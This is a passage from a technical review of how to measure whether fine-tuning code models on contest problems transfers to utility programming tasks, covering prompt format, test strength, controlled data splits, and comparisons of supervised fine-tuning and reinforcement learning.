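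*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) applies the same approach to a coding agent's training data, changing one property at a time. Removing the file-editing steps from the training examples caused a large drop in performance on SWE-bench, whose tasks require file edits.

### The same problems in another format

The most direct way to check the effect of format is to convert the problems from one format to the other. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns function calls into text input by putting each argument on its own line and writing a list as a line of space-separated values. The rule also works in reverse, from text input to function calls, which is more useful here because a utility task that returns a table or a plot has no natural text version.

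Suppose, as in the earlier example, that fine-tuning adds 8 points on unseen contest problems and 3 on utility tasks. The evaluators then rewrite the unseen contest problems as functions, and the gain on them drops to 4 points. The answer format therefore accounts for 4 of the 5 points of distribution-specific gain, and the remaining point comes from algorithms, libraries and other differences.

LiveCodeBench contains problems in both formats, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives models a different prompt for each. Comparing the two groups requires no conversion, but they also come from different contest sites, so a difference in scores may not be due to format alone. Converting the same problems from one format to the other is a cleaner test.

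Klassert put BigCodeBench tasks into a LiveCodeBench-style prompt template. Qwen3-Coder wrote 5,348 correct programs in 11,400 attempts (47%) with the benchmark's short prompt and 6,743 (59%) with the new one. Three other models improved by 10 to 12 percentage points. The new prompt also included worked examples of inputs and outputs, which resolve ambiguities in the tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. It still shows that changing the prompt can raise scores by more than many reported fine-tuning gains.

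Answer length can also mislead. Klassert cut answers off at 4,000 tokens, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano often used them all on reasoning. It produced no program in half of its LiveCodeBench attempts, compared with under 1% of its BigCodeBench attempts with the short wording. Fine-tuning that only shortened this model's reasoning could therefore raise its LiveCodeBench score a lot and its BigCodeBench score hardly at all. Evaluators should count unfinished answers before and after training.

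### Prompts that favour one of the models

Shibaev and colleagues also tested SWE-agent-LM-7B, a model fine-tuned to work as an agent, taking a series of steps with tools. They compared it with its base model on the same method-writing task in two set-ups.

| Set-up | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 52.9% | 5.9% |
| Agent with ten steps | 0.0% | 24.5% |

Fine-tuning lowered the score by 47 points in one set-up and raised it by 25 in the other, so an evaluator who tried only one could have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion. Each set-up suits the model whose training it more closely matches, so comparing each model's best result is fairer. On that comparison, the fine-tuned model is still far behind.

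Running the base model in both formats before any training shows how much the format alone affects its score. *R³L* (2026) does this for mathematics. Two Qwen2.5 models scored about 7 points lower on GSM8K in the paper's training format than in their original format. On most other benchmarks the difference was within 2 points, and a Qwen3 model did better in the new format on several. The format effect on one model is therefore a poor guide to the effect on another.

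Evaluators can also run a few-shot control by putting a few solved utility tasks in the prompt, for both the base model and the fine-tuned one, to show the expected answer format. If the fine-tuned model's utility score then recovers, it had the skill and was using the wrong format. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024) reports that either a function signature or a few examples significantly affects the code a model writes, and that combining them doesn't help. BigCodeBench prompts already give the opening lines of the function, so examples may add little for a model that follows the prompt.

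Examples in the prompt can also lower accuracy. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tested prompts on GSM8K that included five example questions with answers but no reasoning. These examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on average when the models were only asked to answer directly, and raised it by 2.9 points when the models were forced to. A model that is only asked to answer directly may reason anyway, and examples without reasoning probably discourage it from doing so. It's safest to include reasoning in the examples if the models normally reason, and to report scores with and without the examples.

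### Wording

It is unclear whether the stories in contest statements help or hurt a model. *StoryCoder* (2026) rewrote coding problems as narratives and found that models solved more of them. But when *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) rewrote 30 narrative brainteasers as formal mathematical statements, all three models improved.

These results may be compatible. In an example from *StoryCoder*, the narrative makes the constraints and the goal explicit, and a formal restatement can do the same. Perhaps any careful rewriting helps because the rewriter has already done some of the work of understanding the problem. If so, a reworded set is easier than the original, and evaluators need to score the model on it both before and after fine-tuning.

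*A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (2026) sorts existing AtCoder and LeetCode problems into narrative and expository groups instead of rewriting them. The groups therefore contain different problems, which may also differ in difficulty.

### Floors, ceilings and missing facts

A utility set is useless if the model's score on it can't change much. *CodeJudge* (2024) collects some older examples. Codex scored only 0.92% on APPS, so doubling its score would have added less than one percentage point. GPT-4o was near the ceiling on HumanEval, at 90.2%, but scored 56.1% on BigCodeBench.

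The remedy is to match the two sets on the base model's pass rate, but evaluators should select tasks with one batch of samples and compute the "before" score from a fresh batch. Reusing the selection samples biases the score. Suppose the base model has a 30% chance of solving each task, and the evaluators keep only tasks that it failed on its one attempt. The "before" score is then zero by construction. If they run the same model again with no training, it scores about 30%, which looks like a large gain.

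Researchers can also select tasks by whether a different model can solve them. *Hybrid-Gym* used 50 SWE-bench tasks that DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, could solve. This works only if the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) provides some evidence that they are. It reports that two unrelated 8-billion-parameter models had similar patterns of success across types of physics problem (a rank correlation of 0.78).

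The same paper shows why tasks that the base model never solves make a bad test. Qwen3-8B, trained with RL on 190 physics problems, rarely learned to handle a type of problem that it had never solved in 64 attempts before training. Neither a different reward nor more training changed this. Since RL on the problems themselves seldom helps in such cases, RL on contest problems is unlikely to help with utility tasks that the base model never solves.

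Sometimes a model fails a task because it lacks a fact. Contest solutions rarely use pandas, so training on them won't teach a model the argument names of pandas functions. A flat score on tasks that depend on those names shows that the model hasn't become more useful for that work, but not whether its general programming skill has improved. In the physics experiments, a warm-up supplied the missing knowledge. Given the formula, the base model wrote solutions. It was then trained on those solutions paired with the problem without the formula, which added 33 points.

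For utility tasks, evaluators can put the documentation for the necessary library calls in the prompt. If the base model then solves a task it otherwise fails, the task was mostly testing knowledge of the library. Evaluators can report such tasks separately and look for transfer on the rest.

### Sets that are too similar

The opposite mistake is to choose a second set that is nearly in-distribution. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) trained models on contest prompts and used HumanEval as one of its out-of-domain tests, along with tests of mathematics, code understanding and general knowledge. It fairly describes these benchmarks as adjacent to competitive programming rather than identical to it, but HumanEval's short, self-contained functions are much closer to contest problems than to most work with libraries. Spiesberger and colleagues use HumanEval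 as the control for MBPP, which is even more similar to HumanEval than contest problems are.

Problems from after a model's cutoff date may still closely resemble its training data. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what a program outputs for a given input. GPT-4o was right 91.2% of the time on solutions to LeetCode contest problems from before its cutoff date, and 89.4% of the time on solutions to problems from after it. When they made one small change to each of the newer programs, its accuracy fell to 79.6%. They suggest that human-written code has the same common patterns whatever its date, so newer programs are still familiar to a model even if it hasn't seen those exact programs.

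A similar check for code writing would change one rule of a contest problem so that the well-known solution fails. If the altered problems are no harder but scores drop sharply on them, the original problems were more familiar to the model than they seemed.

### Weak tests

Even if fine-tuning doesn't teach a model to exploit weak tests, they shrink the measured gain. If a share $f$ of wrong programs passes, a model whose true score is $r$ appears to score $r + f(1-r)$. When $f$ stays the same after training, the measured gain is

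$$G_{\text{measured}} = (1-f)\,G_{\text{true}}$$

With $f = 0.2$, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8. Klassert counts an average of 17 tests per problem in LiveCodeBench and 5.6 in BigCodeBench. The number of tests is only a rough guide to their strength, but if the utility tests are weaker, equal true gains on the two sets will look like narrow learning.

Evaluators can measure $f$ by running programs they know to be wrong. Shibaev and colleagues used a minimal version of this check. They replaced each Django method with a stub that returns nothing, and dropped the method from their benchmark if every test still passed.

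Extra tests can catch more wrong programs, but they can also reject correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) generated extra tests for 257 problems. On 120 of them, fewer wrong programs passed. On 134, the new tests also rejected some solutions previously counted as correct. A few of those rejections exposed errors in the old labels, but others came from tests that were too strict. So evaluators should also run new tests on known correct programs.

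### Masking part of the training data

These checks are all meant to correct a comparison between two sets that differed from the start. In *SimSCOOD* (2024, first released in 2022), Hajipour, Yu and colleagues argue that it is barely feasible to establish whether two raw collections of code share a distribution. They instead started with one dataset, removed about 3% of the fine-tuning data according to a chosen property, and tested the model on examples with that property.

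They chose which programs to remove by length, syntax or meaning. For length, they removed programs within a narrow range, such as the shortest 3% or a range near the middle. For syntax, they removed every program that contained a certain language element, such as the keyword `true`. For meaning, they used a code model to convert each program into a list of numbers, grouped similar programs into 35 clusters, and removed one cluster.

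The study fine-tuned four models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on two tasks: writing code from a description and repairing faulty code. Some models had full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Others had LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The score is exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference program. The study reports this as a percentage of the score the same model gets on the same examples when nothing is removed from its training data.

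| Removed from training | Writing, full | Writing, LoRA | Repair, full | Repair, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A middle band of lengths | 50–54% | 67–72% | 81–84% | 82–88% |
| The shortest or longest programs | 0–5% | 24–26% | 38–73% | 58–82% |
| A language element | 16–48% | 35–69% | 1–21% | 2–44% |
| A cluster of similar meaning | 32–40% | 51–57% | 60–77% | 69–79% |

Removing the shortest or longest programs from the fine-tuning data severely hurt code generation, while removing a language element hurt code repair the most. These drops occurred even though the pretraining data included similar code.

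LoRA's advantage is the most relevant result for anyone comparing fine-tuning methods. With nothing removed, full fine-tuning and LoRA performed almost equally, so there would have been no reason to choose between them based on an in-distribution test alone. CodeT5, one of the smaller models, scored 22.2 on writing code with full fine-tuning and 21.7 with LoRA.

Putting a few examples back often restored performance. When Hajipour and colleagues put back half of the programs with a removed language element, the fully fine-tuned CodeT5's score on writing code rose from 16% to 94% of its normal level. On the shortest and longest programs, it rose only from 0% to 29%.

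The design's strength is that it tests both versions of a model on the same examples, so difficulty, wording and answer format cancel out. Its main weakness is exact-match scoring, which counts a working program as a failure if it differs from the reference. A model that has never trained on a language element may well find another way to write the same thing. The percentages also compare two fine-tuned models, so they don't measure the transfer gain over the base model.

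### Altered and newly generated programs

Yang and colleagues kept the training unchanged and assembled new test programs from three sources. GPT-4o wrote 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching, which should be familiar to any code model. Another 100 list programs were randomly sampled in a small invented language and translated into Python, and are unlikely to resemble anything in a training set. The third source was the LeetCode solutions, with 184 test items from before the models' cutoff dates and 190 from after.

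They then altered each program with a single edit, such as changing `+` to `-` or `<` to `<=`. The edit had to change the output while leaving the program about as complex as before. Besides accuracy, they measured reversion, which is how often a model gives the original program's output when shown the altered program.

The ten models came out between November 2023 and March 2025. Three of them show the range (accuracy on the original programs, then on the altered ones):

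| Programs | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common list functions | 91.7 → 37.3 | 100.0 → 80.1 | 100.0 → 99.9 |
| Sampled list programs | 45.8 → 45.5 | 91.3 → 93.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 |
| LeetCode, before cutoff | 46.8 → 24.0 | 91.2 → 77.9 | 99.9 → 99.9 |
| LeetCode, after cutoff | 34.5 → 25.5 | 89.4 → 79.6 | 99.8 → 99.9 |

DeepSeek-Coder, the oldest of the three, gave the original function's output on 54% of the altered common functions. These answers seem to have come from memorised versions of the functions. The edits made no difference on the sampled programs, which had no memorised versions. The three reasoning models in the study (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ) scored above 95% on every set.

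The reversions may have another cause. The edits didn't change the function names, so an altered binary search was still called `binary_search`. An older model may have relied on the name rather than on any memory of the code. The sampled programs had names like `f1`, which don't indicate what the code does. Renaming the common functions would distinguish between the two explanations.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the newest models generalise strongly, and on these programs they clearly do. But the scores are at the ceiling, so they can't show any remaining difference between familiar and unfamiliar code. A second experiment could show one, because it gave models both versions of a program and let them choose the one they were more confident about. o3-mini chose the original common function 97% of the time, but was evenly split on the sampled programs. It still distinguished typical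 code from atypical code, even though typicality no longer affected its accuracy.

### Some shifts matter more than others

*CodeS*, by Hu, Guo and colleagues, directly compared five kinds of distribution shift. Its models identified which of a fixed list of problems a given program solved, rather than writing code.

On programs from the contest site AtCoder, a small neural network's accuracy fell by 0.1 points on programs by new programmers, 4.9 on later submissions, 36.5 on programs with unusual tokens and 25.8 on programs with an unusual syntactic structure. For CodeBERT, a model pretrained on code, accuracy rose by 0.2 and 1.4 points on the first two shifts and fell by 1.6 and 12.5 points on the token and structure shifts. Pretraining removed most of the drop from unusual tokens but only about half of the drop from unusual structure. Every model scored zero on the fifth shift, which used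 problems outside the classifier's list of possible answers.

A new author or a later date is therefore weak evidence that a test set is out-of-distribution. But the larger drops could reflect difficulty rather than novelty. Hu and colleagues selected the programs most unlike the rest, and these may be hard to classify even for a model trained on similar programs. *SimSCOOD* includes such a model for comparison, but Hu and colleagues don't, so their results can't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. On one larger collection of Python programs, CodeBERT did slightly better on the structurally unusual ones, so unusual structure doesn't guarantee a drop.

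Hu and colleagues also tested four methods for detecting a shift automatically. The simplest, which uses only the classifier's confidence in its top answer, worked best. On the AtCoder programs, it did no better than chance at detecting new programmers but clearly better at detecting unusual tokens and structure, in line with the small network's losses. A similar method might give a quick warning that a proposed utility set is too close to the contest problems, though it would not be reliable enough to use alone.

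### Natural benchmarks and constructed shifts

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) reviews work on language models and sorts studies by where the difference between their datasets comes from. Almost half of the studies used natural shifts, meaning datasets that already differed, as contest problems and BigCodeBench do. In others, the researchers controlled how natural data was split, as in *SimSCOOD*, or generated one of the datasets, as Yang and colleagues did.

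A natural benchmark can show whether contest training makes a model better at work that people want done, but if it doesn't, the benchmark can't show why. A constructed shift can show that one property causes a loss in performance, but a model that handles a missing keyword or an altered comparison sign may still be poor at reshaping a table. Good results on several constructed shifts don't guarantee good results on a natural one either, because small changes that are harmless separately could be harmful together.

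Hajipour and colleagues had to fine-tune a separate model for every slice they removed, which takes a lot of compute for large models and is impossible for outsiders who have only the finished model. Changing the format, wording or documentation in the prompt needs no retraining. For most evaluators, the practical choice is a natural utility set matched on the base model's pass rate, with constructed variants of the same tasks to investigate any gap.

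## Measuring transfer at increasing distances from the training problems

Contest problems and utility tasks are only two points on a scale of distance from the training data. A test problem can also be a training problem to be solved in another programming language, the same task set in a new story, or a different problem that needs similar algorithms. Zhang and colleagues built test sets at each of these distances and called the result the Generalization Spectrum. With a score at each distance instead of only two, evaluators can see how far from the training problems an improvement extends.

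### One problem at five distances

One contest problem in the collection is a maze with two rows of *n* cells. The player starts at the top left and must reach the bottom right, moving only between cells that share a side. Cells switch between ground and lava one at a time, and after each change the program prints whether a path exists. With up to 100,000 columns and 100,000 changes, searching the whole maze after each one would be too slow. Lava blocks the way only when a lava cell in one row is directly or diagonally across from one in the other. A fast program therefore keeps a count of these pairs and prints "Yes" whenever the count is zero.

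The model trains on this problem in Python. The nearest test requires the same program in C++. The next test replaces the maze with a maintenance trolley that has to cross two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen. The input format and the hidden tests are unchanged, so any correct maze program also solves the trolley problem, which makes it a semantic duplicate.

In the fourth problem, the input is a network of cities, some bus routes and pairs of cities, and the task is to find the smallest number of buses needed to travel between each pair. This is also a graph problem, but counting lava pairs doesn't help solve it. The last problem is to determine whether two points in a tree are connected by a path of exactly *k* steps after an edge is added. It was picked at random rather than for its similarity to the maze problem.

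| Level | Example | Still shared with the training problem | Average Codeforces rating | Text similarity | Tag overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Maze, in Python | Everything | 1706 | – | – |
| D1 | Maze, in C++ | Story, tests, method | 1706 | 1.00 | 100% |
| D2 | Trolley | Tests, method | 1736 | 0.51 | 100% |
| D3 | Buses | Family of algorithms | 1905 | 0.37 | 100% |
| D4 | Extra edge in a tree | Contest setting only | 2076 | 0.35 | 17% |

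It's safer to treat the C++ and new-story levels as two separate changes to the training problem than as successive steps away from it. Zhang and colleagues describe the levels as nested, with each one removing one more shared property, but the new-story level seems to go back to Python. Before training, a Llama-based model that they also tested solved 2% of the C++ problems and 16% of the new-story ones, which would be odd if both required C++.

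### How the problems were chosen

The 64 training problems come from Codeforces. On each one, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the 4-billion-parameter model used in the main experiments, passed fewer than 60% of the tests on average but solved the problem at least once in eight attempts. Each training problem has one variant at each of the four other levels, which gives 256 transfer problems.

The new stories needed the most work. GPT-5.2 first had to solve the original problem, then rewrote it with a different setting but the same input and output. Gemini 3 Pro checked that the two versions were equivalent and solved the new one from scratch. Its program had to pass the original tests. About 85% of the new versions passed the equivalence check the first time, and the rest were regenerated until they passed.

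The same-family level is much looser, pairing problems whose algorithms fall in the same one of six broad families. The "data structures" family includes both simple arrays and segment trees, so two paired problems may have little in common. The unrelated problem in the example is about paths in a graph and looks roughly as close to the maze problem as the bus problem does.

Zhang and colleagues used recent problems to limit contamination, but the maze problem was not very recent. It appeared on Codeforces in January 2020 and may well have been in the model's pretraining data, although most of that effect cancels out when the gains are calculated.

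### Comparing models at equal recall

A model that has trained longer on a set of problems usually does better on those problems and on their variants. If one method transfers more than another at the end of training, its model may have learned the training problems more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues therefore save checkpoints (copies of the model) throughout training and compare methods only at checkpoints that solve the same share of the training problems, which they call matched memorisation.

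The paper's results show why RL and SFT should be compared when they solve a similar share of the training problems. When both had reached about 70%, the RL model scored 63% on the C++ versions and the SFT model scored 44%. An earlier RL model, which solved 41% of the training problems, scored only 34% on C++. Comparing that model with the SFT model, which solved 69%, would wrongly suggest that SFT transfers better to C++.

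The comparison between SFT and RL also depends on the level of recall. At about 40% recall, SFT scored 41% on C++ and RL scored 34%. As recall rose, SFT's C++ score hardly changed, while RL's climbed steadily. Anyone claiming that one method transfers better should therefore state the recall level, and preferably show that the result holds at several levels.

Zhang and colleagues report the gain and the normalised gain at each level, and summarise the shape of the curve with a near-far gap. If $g_i$ is the normalised gain at level $i$, the gap is

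$$\frac{g_1+g_2}{2}-\frac{g_3+g_4}{2}$$

A large gap means that the improvement is concentrated close to the training problems, not that the method is worse. As recall went from 60% to 80%, RL's score rose at every level, but it rose faster at the near levels, so the gap grew from 11.7 points to 29.9.

### Results at 60% recall

These are the pass@1 scores, from eight programs per problem, for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and for the versions of it that solve about 60% of the training problems.

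| Training | Steps | Training problems | C++ | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26% | 24% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
| SFT on reference solutions | 900 | 61% | 41% | 31% | 19% | 22% |
| SFT on the model's own solutions | 250 | 60% | 40% | 34% | 29% | 31% |
| RL (GRPO) | 170 | 60% | 54% | 38% | 33% | 35% |
| RL with pseudocode hints | 70 | 60% | 57% | 38% | 23% | 27% |
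| RL with key-idea hints | 60 | 60% | 56% | 35% | 22% | 29% |

Starting at the C++ level and moving further from the training problems, RL's normalised gains are 39.0%, 13.6%, 12.3% and 16.8%. For SFT on reference solutions, they are 21.9%, 3.0%, −7.1% and −0.5%. SFT helped with the same problems in another language, but had almost no effect once the story changed. It made the model worse at other problems of the same family, where its score fell from 24% to 19%, a loss of about a fifth.

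The new-story result is striking because the same programs that SFT had trained the model to write also solve those problems. The problems are not too hard either. When Zhang and colleagues put the solved training problem in the untrained model's prompt, it solved 65% of the original problems and 63% of the new-story versions. On unrelated problems, where the example was not relevant, the same kind of prompt lowered the score to 10%.

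### Errors on the near levels

Over the course of training, 17.6% of the SFT model's C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% of the RL model's. Zhang and colleagues think that imitating Python solutions damaged the SFT model's ability to write C++, while RL, which rewards only working programs, did not.

Compile errors can explain only part of the difference between SFT and RL on C++. If the programs that failed to compile had otherwise passed as often as the rest, SFT's C++ score would be about 50% instead of 41%, and RL's about 57% instead of 54%, so the gap would shrink from 13 points to 7. This estimate is rough because it applies average error rates to a single checkpoint. SFT on the model's own solutions also scored no better on C++ than SFT on reference solutions, even though its compile-error rate was only 6.8%, so most of its failures had other causes.

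GPT-5.2 sorted the failed programs by cause. On the new-story problems, 177 of them used the wrong kind of algorithm before training, compared with 125 after RL and 172 after SFT. On the original problems, the number fell from 116 to 44 with RL and to 62 with SFT. The SFT model had learned which algorithm went with which story, so when the story changed, it chose the wrong kind almost as often as before training.

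C++ is also a fairly easy test of transfer to another language, because pretraining data contains a lot of it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-SFT*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RL on Codeforces problems in one language and tested it in Go, PHP or Ruby. Training in the test language reliably helped, while training in a different one helped little and sometimes did harm. A good result at the C++ level therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to solve problems independently of the language.

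### The model's own solutions

SFT on the model's own solutions uses the same loss function as ordinary SFT and differs only in its training examples. The base model writes many programs, and only those that pass all the tests are used for training. With this change, training raised the score on same-family problems instead of lowering it. The change also raised the score on unrelated problems from 22% to 31%, not far below RL's 35%.

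Much of the difference between SFT and RL at the far levels therefore seems to come from whose solutions the model learns from. This is supported by a test with a third source of solutions, programs written by GPT-OSS-20B, which looked even less like the model's own writing than the reference solutions did. When the model imitated them, its score on unrelated problems dropped to 14%. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found a similar pattern for forgetting, in that SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model kept as much of the old ability as RL did at the same level of new skill.

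The reference-solutions model's longer training doesn't explain its lower score on unrelated problems. It took 900 steps to reach 60% recall, compared with 250 for the own-solutions model, but the gap was already there after 100 steps, when the reference-solutions model scored 19% and the own-solutions model 35%.

### Hints, and a weakness of matching

In hint-assisted RL, the training prompt includes pseudocode or names the key idea, so the model finds successful attempts more easily. With hints, the model reached 60% recall in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170. At that point it was about as good as the ordinary RL model on C++ and new stories but clearly worse on same-family and unrelated problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hints make learning faster but narrower.

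A simpler possible reason is that the hinted model had trained for less time. After 60 steps each, ordinary RL scored 24% on same-family problems and 29% on unrelated ones, while the model with key-idea hints scored 22% and 29%. The hinted model was also far ahead on the training problems and on C++, so at this stage the hints look like a plain improvement. But after about 110 to 120 steps, the hinted model was 12 points behind on same-family problems, though both models scored 30% on unrelated ones.

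Methods matched on recall can still differ in other ways, such as training time. A method that learns the training problems quickly is compared early in its training, before slower, more general changes have had time to build up. It would be better to report comparisons at both equal recall and equal training time.

Early checkpoints can also make a method look worse than it is, because scores outside the training field may fall before they rise. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its scores in other fields often dropped at first, then recovered and passed their starting point. Its LiveCodeBench score was 37.5% before training and 55.1% at the end. The SFT runs on contest problems show no sign of such a recovery, though. Their score on unrelated problems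 was 19%, 26%, 22% and 20% as recall rose from 42% to 69%.

### Where RL's advantage lies

The five levels are meant to measure how far learning from a particular problem transfers. But RL also raised the score on unrelated problems by 13 points, and that gain can't depend on a test problem's connection to a training problem. If the same gain occurs at every level, only improvement beyond 13 points can be attributed to that connection.

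At 60% recall, RL gained 30 points on the C++ versions and SFT gained 17. Subtracting their gains on unrelated problems (13 and 0) leaves 17 points for each. On the new-story versions, the same subtraction leaves almost nothing for either. By this calculation, RL was no better than SFT at carrying a particular solution over to C++, and its larger gain came from the model's general improvement at contest problems. The figures at 70% recall are similar, with 26 points left for RL and 22 for SFT on C++.

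Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger set of 256 training problems. RL and SFT then performed about equally well on same-family and unrelated problems, but RL kept its lead on C++ and a smaller one on new stories. RL therefore did better on these near variants in both experiments, but its advantage at the far levels, which is more interesting to anyone hoping for general skill, appeared clearly only in the smaller experiment.

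It's also unclear what the 13 points consist of, because RL can bring out abilities that a model already had. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised a small Qwen model's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6% by training on a single problem. With some training problems, much of the improvement came from fixing the answer format. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on reward errors, reports that random rewards raised another Qwen model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

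Those were mathematics models with more obvious room for such improvement than Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning. Still, the obvious control is to train on the same 64 contest problems with random rewards. If the score on unrelated problems still rose by ten points or so, the model wouldn't have learned much from the contest problems.

### Sixty-four problems and small models

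With 64 problems per level, a score of 35% has a standard error of 6 points if one program is sampled per problem, and perhaps 4 points if eight are. The 13-point difference between RL and SFT on unrelated problems is probably real. RL's gains on same-family problems (9 points) and unrelated ones (13 points) could easily differ by chance, so these results don't show that sharing a family of algorithms helps. These standard errors may also be too small, because Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas tend to understate uncertainty badly on test sets of this size.

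The new-story scores should be read with particular care because Zhang and colleagues report two different scores for SFT after 500 steps at the same learning rate, 32% in their main comparison and 14% in a comparison of SFT variants. The difference might come from an earlier version of the new-story set, which they say they used for some other runs. If so, the wording of the new stories affects the score about as much as anything this level is supposed to measure.

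The average difficulty rating rises by 370 points from the training problems to the unrelated ones, but the untrained model solves between 22% and 29% at every level. All the levels therefore start with similar headroom, which makes the difference in difficulty less of a problem. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) lacked this safeguard in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write simulations of bouncing balls, and it scored 70–85% on simulations like the training ones but only single digits on the hardest variants. Those variants were harder as well as further from the training data, so the drop can't be attributed to distance alone.

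The SFT runs are an unusually extreme case of fine-tuning. With 64 training problems and a batch size of 64, every step is a full pass through the data, so the model at 60% recall had trained on each reference solution about 900 times. Developers normally use far more problems and only a few passes. Ren and colleagues used about 20,000 examples and eight passes, and found broad improvement in their largest Qwen3 model but little or none in one with 1.7 billion parameters. Both the small training set and the small model could make SFT look narrower than it usually is.

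The main findings carried over to a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at least in direction. At about 50% recall, RL scored 13% on C++ and SFT scored 6%, while on new stories RL scored 25% and SFT scored 20%. But this model is also small, and developers now train much larger ones on far more data for contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), for example, combines large-scale problem collection, synthetic solutions, SFT and RL. A model trained that way may not have the same curve.

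### A sixth level

Even the furthest level consists of Codeforces problems, so RL's 13-point gain there might reflect better programming in general or only better contest programming. Adding utility tasks as a sixth level would distinguish between these explanations.

The levels would then include the three groups needed to break down the gain fully: the training problems (seen), the unrelated contest problems (unseen) and the utility tasks (out-of-distribution). For RL at 60% recall, the model gained 35 points on the training problems and 13 on the unrelated contest problems, so the item-specific gain is 22 points. If it also gained 10 points on the utility tasks, the remaining 13 points would be 3 of distribution-specific gain and 10 of transfer. If it gained only 1 point on the utility tasks, they would be 12 and 1. For SFT, a zero gain on the unrelated contest problems could mean that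 a loss of general ability cancelled out a gain in contest skill, and a fall on the utility tasks would be a sign of that.

The sixth level would need several hundred tasks that the untrained model solves about a quarter of the time, plus the unrelated contest problems rewritten as functions, to control for format.

Evaluators could also write utility tasks paired with the training problems. For the maze, the task might be to write a function that takes a table of closures on two railway lines and adds a column showing whether the trolley could still reach the depot after each one. The method is the same, but the model also has to handle a table with pandas. If it solves the trolley problem as a contest problem but fails this one, it can apply the algorithm, and the obstacle is the format or the library. Evaluators would still need ordinary utility tasks, because most of them don't require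 a contest algorithm.

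## What comparisons have found about supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues found that, at equal recall, RL carried over to variants of the training problems better than SFT did, but they tested only on contest problems. Other studies have trained a model on one kind of coding work and tested it on quite different kinds, including tasks that depend on libraries. Most of these studies used only RL, but one from Meta trained the same base model separately with each method.

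### Training on repository issues

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to fix bugs in real software. They built the training problems from GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), leaving out every repository that SWE-bench uses. The model was given a bug report and the full text of the relevant files, and had to write an edit. The reward was −1 for an edit in the wrong format. For any other edit, it was between 0 and 1, based on textual similarity to the change the project had accepted. Calculating the reward didn't involve running any code.

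The SFT version started from the same base model and pull requests. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote reasoning and edits for the pull requests, and the researchers used the accepted changes to filter out bad outputs. They then mixed in general coding and conversation data to keep the model versatile.

| Test | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repair only, right files supplied) | 5.4 | 29.6 | 34.8 |
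| HumanEval+ | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, short wording | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, long wording | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, predicting its output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

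Wei and colleagues conclude that RL on one narrow task gave the model general reasoning skills, while SFT made it worse on average outside that task. They count library use among the areas where RL helped. But on BigCodeBench-Hard, which tests library use, the RL model solved exactly as many tasks as the base model, 42 of 148 with the short wording and 43 with the long one.

The SFT model solved four and seven fewer of those tasks. With 148 tasks, the standard error of such a difference is about 5 percentage points if the two models' scores are treated as independent, and still nearly 4 by Wang's rule of thumb for paired results, so neither drop is clearly real. On HumanEval+, the RL model solved six more problems than the base model and the SFT model solved five fewer, but these differences aren't clearly real either.

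Whether the SFT model declines on average depends on how MATH is scored. Its average over the five areas (short functions, library use, code reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge) is 1.3 points below the base model's with the strict MATH score and 0.7 points above it with the lenient one. Most of RL's gain on MATH also comes from format, since it shrinks from 10.5 points to 2.8 with the lenient score. CRUXEval is therefore the best remaining evidence of transfer, and SFT gained nearly as much as RL on it.

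Format may explain much of the in-distribution gain too. The base model put 12.2% of its repairs in the right format, compared with about 96% for both trained models. Among correctly formatted repairs, 44% of the base model's were correct, compared with 31% of the SFT model's and 36% of the RL model's. The base model probably got the format right more often on easy problems, so these figures don't show that training made the model worse at repairs. But the jump from 5.4 to 34.8 greatly overstates how much better the model became at finding faults.

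### Training on one field at a time

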